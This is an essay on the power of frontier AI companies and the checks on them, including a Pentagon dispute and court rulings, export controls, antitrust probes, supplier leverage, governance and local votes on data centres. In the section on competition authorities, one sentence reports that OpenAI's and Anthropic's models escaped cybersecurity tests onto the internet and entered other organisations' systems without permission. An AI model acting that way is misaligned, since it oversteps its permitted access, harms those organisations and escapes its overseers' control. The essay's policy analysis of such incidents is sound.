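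The safety reason may be sincere and still have this effect. Flaws in the most widely used software threaten the most people, and the largest technology companies make much of that software, so anyone choosing partners purely to protect the public would have picked many of the same companies. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft have also invested in Anthropic and sell its models, so outsiders cannot tell from the list alone how much commercial ties mattered. They could judge better if they knew whether the makers of small but important programs could join on the same terms, and whether the partners kept their advantage after repairing the flaws.

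### What could keep a private lead from growing

A firm that withholds its best model still has to pay for research. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd treats revenue as part of the feedback loop, since more revenue buys more compute. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, so the company would lose customers quickly if it sold only old models while OpenAI and Google sold new ones.

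How much a firm can withhold without losing customers depends on how far ahead it is. If its best model is only twice as capable as its rivals' models, it must sell something close to its best to stay ahead. With a sixteenfold lead, it could sell a model twice as capable as anything its rivals offered and keep one eight times more capable than the one it sold. The need for revenue therefore restrains the firm less as its lead grows. Google, which earns most of its money from other products, has more room to withhold a model even without a large lead.

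Rivals are accelerating too, since OpenAI's agents are also doing more of its research, and nothing in METR's findings suggests that only Anthropic has learned to use AI this way. Cotra's calculation already assumes that the rival follows the same accelerating path, but she would be wrong if rivals began to reach each new level sooner after the leader than they do now. Comparing the firms' released models cannot show whether that is happening, because some firms may be holding back more than others.

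Ideas and staff also move between firms. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, and Anthropic's own founders came from OpenAI. A researcher who changes jobs brings a sense of which approaches worked, which can save the new employer months of failed experiments. Anthropic's redactions show that it takes this seriously, since it would have little reason to hide evidence that could not help anyone else. Such leaks could become rarer if agents ran most of the experiments, because fewer people would know the methods well enough to take them to another firm.

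A shortage of compute could slow the loop even for a firm that kept every secret. Davidson argues that Anthropic's twofold acceleration rules out the strictest version of this objection, that extra research labour achieves almost nothing without extra chips. But a shortage could still begin to matter later. Some methods may also need very large training runs to test, and adding more agents would not make those runs much cheaper.

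Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, object more broadly. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on human and organizational change than on the models' capabilities. For example, AI might find new drugs much faster, but patients would still wait years for clinical trials. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

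The second point matters for METR's estimate because the estimate covers well-specified tasks, the kind on which AI has improved most. If choosing good research questions remains a human job, faster coding and testing will speed up the loop only until people become the bottleneck. OpenAI's figures fit this, since its agents do little planning. But the figures also show that the agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months, so an agent's failure at a task in 2026 is weak evidence that agents will still fail at it in 2028.

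The argument about organizational change is stronger against some uses of a private lead than against others. An AI laboratory needs nobody's permission to let agents run its experiments, and its staff are unusually willing to try, so it faces less friction than a hospital does. The firm faces more friction when it wants to use the model to make something physical. It would need factories, suppliers and regulators to turn a private drug discovery into income, and the same holds for most of the weapons that worry Cotra. It would need much less cooperation from others to trade on financial markets or break into computer systems.

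### Signs that internal use is replacing sales

If a firm began keeping its best models for itself, one sign would be a change in who uses its chips. Every frontier firm divides its compute between research and customers, and such a firm would give its own agents a growing share while turning paying customers away. It could make this change quickly. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Within a week, reinforcement learning on models of that class was using 59 percent less compute, and researchers had offset about 85 percent of the drop by moving work to other models. Anthropic seems to have been shifting toward customers in the third quarter, when it rented expensive extra capacity as demand grew.

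A longer wait between a model's first internal use and its sale would be another sign, especially if rivals were already selling equally good models. The developer would then be giving up revenue without protecting anyone, because the dangerous abilities would already be on the market. No such delay is visible yet at Anthropic, which released three versions of Claude Fable between June and November 2026. But a developer could release models quickly and still keep a stronger one private, so evaluators would also have to compare the best internal model with the best one on sale every few months.

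A firm's accounts would eventually show the change too. If its income from selling access to models stopped growing while it earned more from drugs, software or trading profits that its own models had produced, customers of its AI would have lost much of their influence over it. Investors in a listed company such as Anthropic could see that shift, but not how the firm divided its chips or how far its private models had advanced, unless it told them or gave evaluators access and let them publish their findings.

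## What power can an AI firm hold without a monopoly?

Market power is control over price and quality. A frontier firm with several close rivals may have little of it, yet still decide who may use its strongest systems, how its model answers hundreds of millions of people, and what a government without its own model can do. Market shares and profit margins measure this kind of power poorly.

### Answers, access, security and law

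Frontier firms write the rules that their models follow. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its rules a constitution. Both cover matters such as when to refuse a request and how to discuss politics. One change in training can alter an enormous number of conversations, as happened in April 2025 when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users. A slant is harder to notice in a chatbot than in a newspaper, because people read a chatbot's answers alone and each answer is different, while newspaper readers all see the same page and can argue about it. Users who do notice a slant can switch, but that helps only if a rival's rules are different.

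A firm can also choose its customers, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Refusing a customer does little harm if a rival sells something as good, so this power grows with the firm's lead. Konwinski, who co-founded the software company Databricks and funds open AI research, warns in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) of a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can work with the best systems only if a few companies let them. Konwinski points out that universities made many of the discoveries behind these systems and can now hardly get access to them.

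A government that uses a private model for intelligence or cyber defence needs the developer's cooperation. Cotra's worry about relying on Claude for protection against Claude is an extreme case of this dependence. But the developer also depends on the government. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), a paper from the Czech Academy of Sciences, compares the ties between Washington and the technology companies to the older ones between the military and its suppliers, with public money helping to build an industry that the state then could not do without. A state in that position has a strong reason both to bargain with the firm and to control it.

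Finally, firms help shape the laws that govern them. They know more about their models than legislators do, and they can pay for campaigns. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who wanted stricter AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. Rivalry between firms can therefore limit their political influence, but only on issues on which they disagree.

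### What counts as holding a firm accountable

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify what it did, the forum can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, but if none are possible, the actor is only supplying information. Publishing documents is not enough, because nobody in particular has to examine them. Consulting people before a decision is not enough either, because it does not oblige anyone to answer for the decision afterwards.

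Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy from the summer of 2026 under which the company could silently worsen Claude's answers to users who seemed to be training competing models. Many researchers objected that Anthropic would be changing the model's behaviour without telling the user, and the company reversed the policy.

In Bovens's terms, Anthropic was the actor and the research community was the forum. Researchers questioned and condemned the policy, and the company risked its reputation among people it hopes to hire. But the researchers had no right to demand an explanation. Users who received worse answers without notice would not have known to ask, and outsiders had no ready way to confirm that the practice had stopped. By his definition this was informal accountability at best, and it worked because Anthropic cared what the researchers thought.

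Anthropic also had a reason for the policy, since it suspected rivals of distilling Claude, and American security agencies later recommended much the same practice. Researchers and officials reached opposite judgements, but neither bound the company. Konwinski complains that Anthropic's leaders "assumed the decision was theirs to make", and it was theirs, because no forum had authority over it.

### Four firms with $10 trillion each

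Goldstein and Salib describe a future in which AI firms have almost no market power but are still "immensely powerful". They suppose that AI raises global growth to 10 percent a year, a rate South Korea and China have reached in recent decades, so annual world output rises from about $110 trillion today to $672 trillion by 2045. In this scenario, the four leading AI companies have by then automated about 6 percent of the economy, and each has annual revenue of $10 trillion, about fifteen times that of Walmart or Amazon today.

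Competition among the four, and from followers with slightly older models, keeps prices just above the cost of energy and computing. Profit margins fall to around 1 percent, roughly what American grocery stores earn, so each company makes about $100 billion a year. Only firms such as Apple and Google earn that much now, but $100 billion would be about 0.015 percent of the world's output in 2045, a smaller share than Google's profits are today. Most of the gains would go to the companies' customers, and Goldstein and Salib think wealth inequality could fall.

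They present this as a plausible and surprising outcome, not a forecast. It is also hard to reconcile with their own account of fixed costs. If prices cover little more than the cost of running the models, the money for research has to come out of the $100 billion. That sum is only twice what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026, although the economy would be six times as large. Either the real margin before research would have to be higher, or the four companies would struggle to pay for better models. Margins this thin would therefore limit at least one source of power, a lasting lead in capability.

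### Whether thin margins would limit their influence

Political influence costs the same number of dollars however large the company buying it. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, estimated that spending on the 2024 federal elections totaled about $16 billion. One of Goldstein and Salib's companies could pay six times that from a single year's profit. Competition would do little to discourage such spending, because $1 billion a year on politics would add only 0.01 percent to the company's costs. A rival that spent nothing on politics could therefore undercut it by only one cent on a $100 purchase.

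Thin margins also make it cheap to turn a customer away. If a customer pays $1 billion a year and the margin is 1 percent, the firm loses only $10 million in profit by refusing the business, provided it can avoid the cost of serving that customer. With a margin of 50 percent, it would lose $500 million. The customer can turn to three other sellers, but that protection fails if all four refuse for the same reason, such as a government order or a shared fear of misuse. A firm loses even less money by changing the rules its model follows when it answers, and customers will punish the firm for this only if they notice.

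Size would give the companies influence over governments even if they never sought it. If one of the four stopped working, the other three would each have to expand by a third to replace it, and with such thin margins they would be unlikely to keep that much capacity idle. They would also be financially fragile, since a 2 percent rise in costs would turn a $100 billion profit into a loss of about $98 billion. Managers would know that a government could not easily let their company fail, as several governments learned with their largest banks in 2008.

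Thin margins would do more to limit the wealth of the owners, who would have less to spend on newspapers, foundations or private projects than the owners of a monopoly of the same size. But the managers would still direct $9.9 trillion a year in costs, more than the US federal government spends now, and would decide which regions got data centres and which suppliers got contracts. If one of those suppliers had a monopoly, as Goldstein and Salib concede could happen in chips, much of the profit and some of the power would move to that supplier.

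### When the powerful no longer need people

The scenario leaves open what happens to people whose work the four companies have automated. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays, starts from the idea that governments and companies treat people well partly because they need them. A state builds schools and honest courts because productive citizens pay more tax. Technology companies offer high salaries and free meals because they compete for scarce engineers. If AI can do the same work for less, that reason disappears, and people lose much of their power to make demands.

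Drago and Laine compare this with the resource curse, in which some countries rich in oil or minerals have poor populations and undemocratic governments. A rentier state lives largely on payments for a resource, so it needs its citizens' taxes less. AI companies would be the new source of such income. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest watching for government revenue in rich democracies to start resembling that of the oil states.

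Drago and Laine acknowledge that resource wealth does not always end badly. Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and it put the proceeds into a public fund now worth over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine also cite a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 a year, and each had had the same autocrat in power for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt spend more on welfare. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could remove that threat.

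*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the wider claim that AI could gradually weaken people's influence over economies, cultures and states. Some of that influence is explicit, through means such as voting and choosing what to buy. The rest is implicit, because these systems cannot run without human workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who might refuse to cooperate. AI could weaken both kinds, and a loss in one area would make losses in others more likely. For example, companies that no longer need workers could lobby a state that no longer needs workers' taxes. Nobody has to plan this or even benefit from it for long. Executives who hand decisions to AI because their competitors do so would lose influence too.

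Jedlička objects that these feedbacks all run in one direction. In such scenarios, a society slides towards disaster without strikes, new parties or serious conflict, although earlier technologies provoked plenty of all three. Workers who expect to lose their bargaining power in ten years can also use it now, while employers and governments still need them. This makes a smooth decline less likely, but the resistance could still fail. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) treats an AI-driven collapse of democratic institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome bad enough to deserve attention, and considers great abundance and freedom possible as well.

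### What oil did to democracy

The comparison with oil depends on how strong the evidence on oil is. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, analysed 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found a strong association between oil exports and authoritarian rule, both within and outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar association, but farm exports did not. Ross found at least limited support for three explanations. Governments with oil money can tax lightly and hand out favours, so people demand less of them. They can also afford larger security forces. Finally, growth from oil may not bring the social changes, such as more education and specialised work, that tend to precede democracy.

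Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in 2011. They followed each country over time, using data that began in 1800, because countries with oil may differ from others in ways that also make them authoritarian. They plotted resource income against a standard democracy score in 53 countries that relied on resources. Income and democracy moved in opposite directions in only eight countries, rose together in 19, and showed no clear pattern in the other 26. Haber and Menaldo concluded that there was no resource curse.

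Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and objected that a country's own past is the wrong comparison. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil changed faster. Oil producers and other countries moved to democracy at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980, but after 1980 the others did so at more than twice the producers' rate. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to the wave of nationalisations in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Governments took about half of the profits in the early 1960s and 98 percent by 1974, according to a study they cite. They say they cannot prove this explanation without better data on nationalisation.

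They measured a modest effect. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by about one point out of 100 over five years if it began in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. They think these figures understate the harm because their model combines autocracies and democracies, while other studies find that oil helps autocracies survive but has no average effect on democracies.

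Smith and Waldner later narrowed the claim further in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (2021), arguing that any curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Indonesia and oil producers in Latin America became democracies, and Smith and Waldner think oil may even have helped some new democracies last. Ross, in a review of the field titled *Politics of the resource curse*, still concludes that petroleum makes authoritarian governments more durable, but says that researchers have mined the usual country-by-year data "up to (and perhaps beyond) the point of diminishing returns".

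This record supports a weaker claim than the one Drago and Laine need. Oil money probably helped some autocrats stay in power, but there is little sign that it turned established democracies into autocracies, and most frontier firms are in the United States. But no oil state has been able to replace nearly all its workers, soldiers and officials. If AI made that possible, oil states would be a poor guide to how bad things might get.

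### Where an AI firm differs from an oil state

An oil state governs the people it neglects. It runs the police and the courts, and people can leave only by emigrating. A frontier firm has no such authority over its customers and depends on a state to enforce its contracts and protect its data centres. It can also lose its source of income much faster, because followers have been matching frontier models within months, while a rival cannot copy an oil field.

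The more important difference is who receives the money. In Andersen and Ross's account, the damage to democracy appeared only after governments took the profits from private companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to the oil companies of the 1950s than to the oil states of the 1980s. By that analogy, the danger would grow if a government began to live on income from AI, through taxes or ownership, and so relied less on taxing its citizens' wages.

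But few countries produced much oil before the 1950s, so the earlier period is weak evidence that private control is harmless. A democracy score also leaves out some of what private companies did. After Iran nationalised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company in 1951, Britain and the United States helped to overthrow Iran's prime minister in 1953. The company could not have done this alone, but it was important enough to Britain for the British government to act.

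Thin margins would also make it hard for a state to fund itself from AI firms' profits. In Goldstein and Salib's scenario, the four companies together earn $400 billion, so even a 100 percent tax would raise only 0.06 percent of the world's output, and governments would still need to tax something else. Nayebi (2026) notes in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* that competition in AI may be fairer but can shrink the profits a state could tax to support people who lose their work.

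The curse could still arise if large profits went elsewhere, for instance to the owners of land, power stations and chip factories, or to companies that had replaced their staff with AI. A clerk whose employer can buy the same work for a few dollars has lost bargaining power even if the seller of the AI makes no profit. Drago and Laine's argument about workers therefore holds up better than their analogy between AI laboratories and oil states.

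### Cheap models in many hands

The opposing view is that cheap AI spreads power. A person with a capable model can write software, check a contract or contest a tax bill without hiring a specialist, and a company of three people can attempt work that used to take a department. Goldstein and Salib note predictions that AI will reduce the money and staff needed to start a business, which would favour small firms over large ones. Open-weight models also offer some protection against frontier firms, since no developer can change how a downloaded copy answers.

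Konwinski wants a publicly and privately funded research commons to do for AI what open protocols did for the internet. The internet's designers let anyone build on its basic protocols without asking permission, and whole industries grew up that no single company had planned. He accepts that the commons could not match the budgets of the largest laboratories. The precedent is less reassuring than he suggests, because Google and Facebook also grew up on those protocols. Openness helped them challenge the incumbents of their day but did not stop them from becoming dominant themselves.

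Access to the same model does not give everyone the same power. A citizen may be able to run one copy of an open-weight model while a ministry or a large company runs a million. Small firms gain most where one good answer is enough, as in drafting a contract, and least where running more copies gets better results, as in surveillance or searching for new drugs. Cheap models also help business owners more than job seekers, because a company that needs only three people benefits its founders but offers few jobs to anyone else. Some of those who gain will be dangerous. Goldstein and Salib, who oppose antitrust action against AI firms for now, want governments to regulate the risk that terrorists or hostile states will use AI to make biological weapons or attack computer systems.

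### What each view predicts

The views disagree about things that governments and researchers can measure.

| View | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and Salib's scenario | AI firms' revenue grows enormously while prices stay close to costs | One firm keeps much higher margins than its rivals for years |
| *The Intelligence Curse* | Governments rely more on taxes from highly automated companies and spend less on schools and welfare | Those taxes grow and spending on people grows with them |
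| Gradual disempowerment | Votes, strikes and boycotts change less and less, even where no firm is dominant | People keep winning policies that are costly to automated companies and agencies |
| Cheap models spread power | Small and new firms take a growing share of sales and profits | Small firms adopt AI widely, but large ones still gain share |

Research on oil suggests that trouble would begin in autocracies. Those with large incomes from AI should last longer than those without, while established democracies should change little. A sharp fall in public spending on people in a rich democracy would suggest that AI was having an effect that oil had not.

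Several of these predictions could come true together, with prices staying close to costs and small firms flourishing while employees in general lost their bargaining power. That loss would probably show up in wages before it showed up in tax receipts or school budgets, because employers can respond to cheaper AI sooner than governments can rewrite their budgets. If wages fell steadily as a share of national income while AI firms' margins stayed thin, Goldstein and Salib would be right that the market was competitive, but competition would not have protected the workers whose labor it made cheaper.

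## Which checks outside the market still bind AI firms?

Besides customers, a frontier AI firm needs governments that let it sell its models, suppliers that provide chips, investors who cover its losses, researchers who agree to work for it, and towns that accept data centres. Any of them can refuse. A refusal counts as a check if it makes the firm give up something it wanted to do and if the same people could refuse again.

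### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets without a human decision. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons on its own, and that surveillance law was written without AI's capabilities in mind.

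According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats treated Claude as both a danger to national security and essential. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

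Several agencies cut off Claude the same day. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Hegseth could act because the department had many other suppliers, as he had told Amodei, and OpenAI soon signed an agreement of its own. Competition between frontier firms therefore made it easier for the government to punish one of them.

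Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. The older one, from 2010, concerns sabotage by an "adversary". In March Judge Rita Lin of the California court suspended the designation under that law, along with Trump's and Hegseth's wider bans. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. She also found that Anthropic could not see, change or switch off a model once it was running on the department's systems. The day after the department formally designated Anthropic a risk, the official who had called the company hostile wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" on a new contract. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

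The other law, from 2018, covers manipulation by "any person", and the federal appeals court in Washington hears challenges to it. In April that court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing wartime procurement against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) points out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. This is compatible with Lin's finding, because the training happens before Anthropic delivers the model. The majority also held that the department had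 excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

The judges disagreed mainly about whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. The majority thought it did not, so a company that openly limits what its product will do can qualify. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In her dissent, she argued that Congress had meant the law for deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that, on the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce limits that the department found unreasonable would count as a risk. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar criticism in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

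The 2018 designation is still in force. The government maintains that Lin's ruling does not affect it, because the two designations are "distinct agency actions" (MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026)). On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, but they had not answered by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects them to agree, since the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The department has continued to replace Claude, and in September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other models by October (Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Hegseth also banned all dealings with Anthropic, but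 the Justice Department conceded in court that military contractors could still use Claude for their other work (the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*).

The government showed that it could hurt a frontier firm within hours, but it did not make Anthropic drop its two limits. It is also unclear whether the public would have gained if Anthropic had dropped them, since one of the limits protected Americans from surveillance by their own government. Hegseth's best argument was that voters choose the president but not Amodei, and that an army cannot plan around a supplier's moral judgements. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Lin said the department was free to do, but it does not justify threatening companies that use Claude for unrelated work. Accountability also requires that the firm can explain itself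 to someone who judges its conduct. Hegseth announced the punishment on social media before the department had finished the paperwork, and the government gave its reasons only when a lawsuit forced it to.

### Export controls on Claude Fable 5

The government got more from Anthropic when it used a different power and restricted who could use the company's models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over cybersecurity concerns, Newsday reported. Anthropic took Fable offline, although it had planned to make the model its main source of revenue, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards against a weakness that Amazon researchers had found. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result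 a "fragile truce".

Anthropic changed its product this time, and the government could force it to do so again. Mythos 5, the company's strongest model, came back only for American organisations that the government approved. The safeguards may have protected the public, but some users complained that Fable had become worse at biology and programming. No court tested whether the danger justified the order, and 18 days is too short for most lawsuits to matter.

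### What competition authorities have done

Competition authorities can block mergers, change contracts and seek fines, but they have mostly just studied frontier AI firms. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered two AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and three cloud companies that had invested in them, Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, to provide information about their partnerships. By the FTC's count, the cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in the two developers. The FTC's staff report of January 2025 found that the deals required the developers to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services and gave the investors access to sensitive technical and business information. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said such partnerships could create lock-in and deprive start-ups of what they needed.

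The FTC did not follow the report with a case against any of the partnerships. It had prepared the report under its power to study an industry, which does not require it to accuse anyone. Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman three days after the report came out, had dissented from part of it in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025). Britain's Competition and Markets Authority spent over a year examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. In March 2025 it decided that it could not review the deal as a merger, because Microsoft influenced OpenAI but did not control it.

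Authorities have acted more firmly when a company used an older product to favour its own AI. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend a rule that kept rival chatbots off WhatsApp, and Meta exempted Italian phone numbers from it. In Britain, Microsoft could face special rules because of its strength in business software, where it sells its Copilot assistant (Hale (2026), in *Microsoft set for further crackdown from UK competition watchdog*). Both firms control how AI reaches its users. OpenAI and Anthropic have no product like WhatsApp or Word, so competition authorities have fewer grounds to act against them. That may change, since regulators in America and Europe are investigating the risk of monopoly in important parts of the AI industry (Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*).

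For now, OpenAI and Anthropic face more pressure over safety. In the summer of 2026, each disclosed that its models had escaped from cybersecurity tests onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. The FTC subpoenaed both companies for records in October, according to Stanciuc's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026). The European Commission plans to open formal proceedings against them as early as December, according to Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026). The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a developer's worldwide annual revenue, which for Anthropic would be more than $1 billion based on 2026 revenue. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which would matter more than a fine to a company with that much cash.

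Competition law might even hinder safety if firms that want to agree on limits fear that enforcers will treat them as a cartel. In September a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem (Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

### Suppliers want a share of the profits

Nvidia can decide which customers receive scarce chips first, and a cloud company can decide whose data centre to build next. A firm that waits six months for chips may lose its place at the frontier. Outsiders seldom learn how suppliers make these choices, but Microsoft's changing agreement with OpenAI shows how one supplier used its leverage.

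Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. By January 2025 OpenAI wanted more computing capacity than Microsoft was willing to build, and Microsoft exchanged its exclusive position for a right of first refusal on new capacity. OpenAI then needed Microsoft's consent to become a more conventional company, in which investors could own ordinary shares. After negotiating for much of 2025, the two companies reached a deal in October. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal and received a stake of about 27 percent, rights to use OpenAI's technology until 2032, and a promise that OpenAI would buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

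Microsoft could delay OpenAI's plans for months, and it used that power to obtain shares, technology and sales. It had little reason to ask for restrictions on OpenAI's models, since it sold them too. Its power also weakened as OpenAI found other suppliers. Nvidia also benefits when its customers grow, and in September 2025 it announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. A supplier might cut off a frontier firm to help its own competing models, or because a government told it to, but it is unlikely to do so on the public's behalf.

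### What shareholders can see and decide

A company listed in the United States must publish audited accounts every year and unaudited ones every quarter, and report many kinds of major events within four business days. It must also describe its main risks, its executives' pay and its largest shareholders, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus how much revenue came from customers who broke its rules and how much it owed its suppliers. In a later amendment, it disclosed that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research.

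These rules exist to help people value shares. A company has to disclose a dangerous model if the danger could materially affect its finances, but it does not have to publish test results for every model it keeps private. It can also ask to leave trade secrets out of the contracts it files.

Shareholders can do little about what they learn unless they have votes. Anthropic's offering sold only about 6 percent of the company, so the buyers could not outvote everyone else even with one vote per share. Before the listing, Anthropic had also given the power to choose a majority of its directors to a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin control just over half the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. OpenAI's directors answer to a nonprofit foundation.

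OpenAI's nonprofit foundation still controls the company partly because the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on it. OpenAI had planned to end that control, and SoftBank had agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion that could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. But the attorneys general supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the plan. In May 2025, after talks with both, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead in October. Under that plan, the foundation appoints and removes the company's directors, and a safety committee can halt the release of a model.

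The attorneys general therefore made a frontier firm give up something it wanted, and they can still enforce the terms. But their authority came from OpenAI's origins as a charity, so they would have no such authority over Google. Whether the safety committee restrains OpenAI depends on who sits on it.

### Whether employees are losing their leverage

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Within three days more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. The board had the legal right to choose the chief executive, but keeping Altman out risked losing most of the staff, without whom the company could barely have operated.

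The employees were loyal to Altman, but they also had money at stake, because they were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Their revolt defeated a board whose duty was to put the nonprofit's mission ahead of profit. Employees have also acted for less personal reasons. In 2018 about 4,000 Google workers signed a petition against Project Maven, a military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. Google also promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in 2025.

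A mass resignation would probably do less damage now, because OpenAI's agents could keep writing code if the programmers left. The people who choose which experiments to run remain hard to replace. Suppose a firm that once depended on 700 people came to depend on 70. A walkout by those 70 would be just as damaging and much easier to organise. But offering each of them $10 million to stay would cost the firm $700 million, compared with $7 billion for all 700. Leverage may therefore pass to a small group of very well-paid researchers, who may have less in common with the public than a larger workforce did.

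Employees can also warn outsiders about what a firm is doing. A California law passed in 2025 protects staff who assess dangerous risks from AI and report them to the authorities. A laboratory that needs fewer people is likely to have fewer who see something worth reporting. Staff already have little say over decisions made outside their own company. In March 2026 employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, but the appeals court ruled against Anthropic.

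### Votes against data centres

People can block a data centre proposed near their homes even if they have never used AI. On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres in 10 states, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026), the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

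These votes can delay a frontier firm's growth while compute is scarce. They affect private models as much as public ones, since both run on the same chips. But a developer that loses in one town can try the next, or another country, and existing data centres mostly keep running. Residents also have no say over what runs in a data centre, so a firm could meet every demand about water and power without changing its models. A town that needed the tax revenue might welcome the firm.

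### How these checks compare with losing users

| Who can refuse | How fast | What they can affect | Whose interests they mainly serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Days to try a rival; years to bring down MySpace | Revenue from products on sale | Customers, especially large ones |
| Federal government | Hours for the Pentagon's ban; 18 days of export controls | Sales, contracts and access to models | Voters in principle, but also the officials in power |
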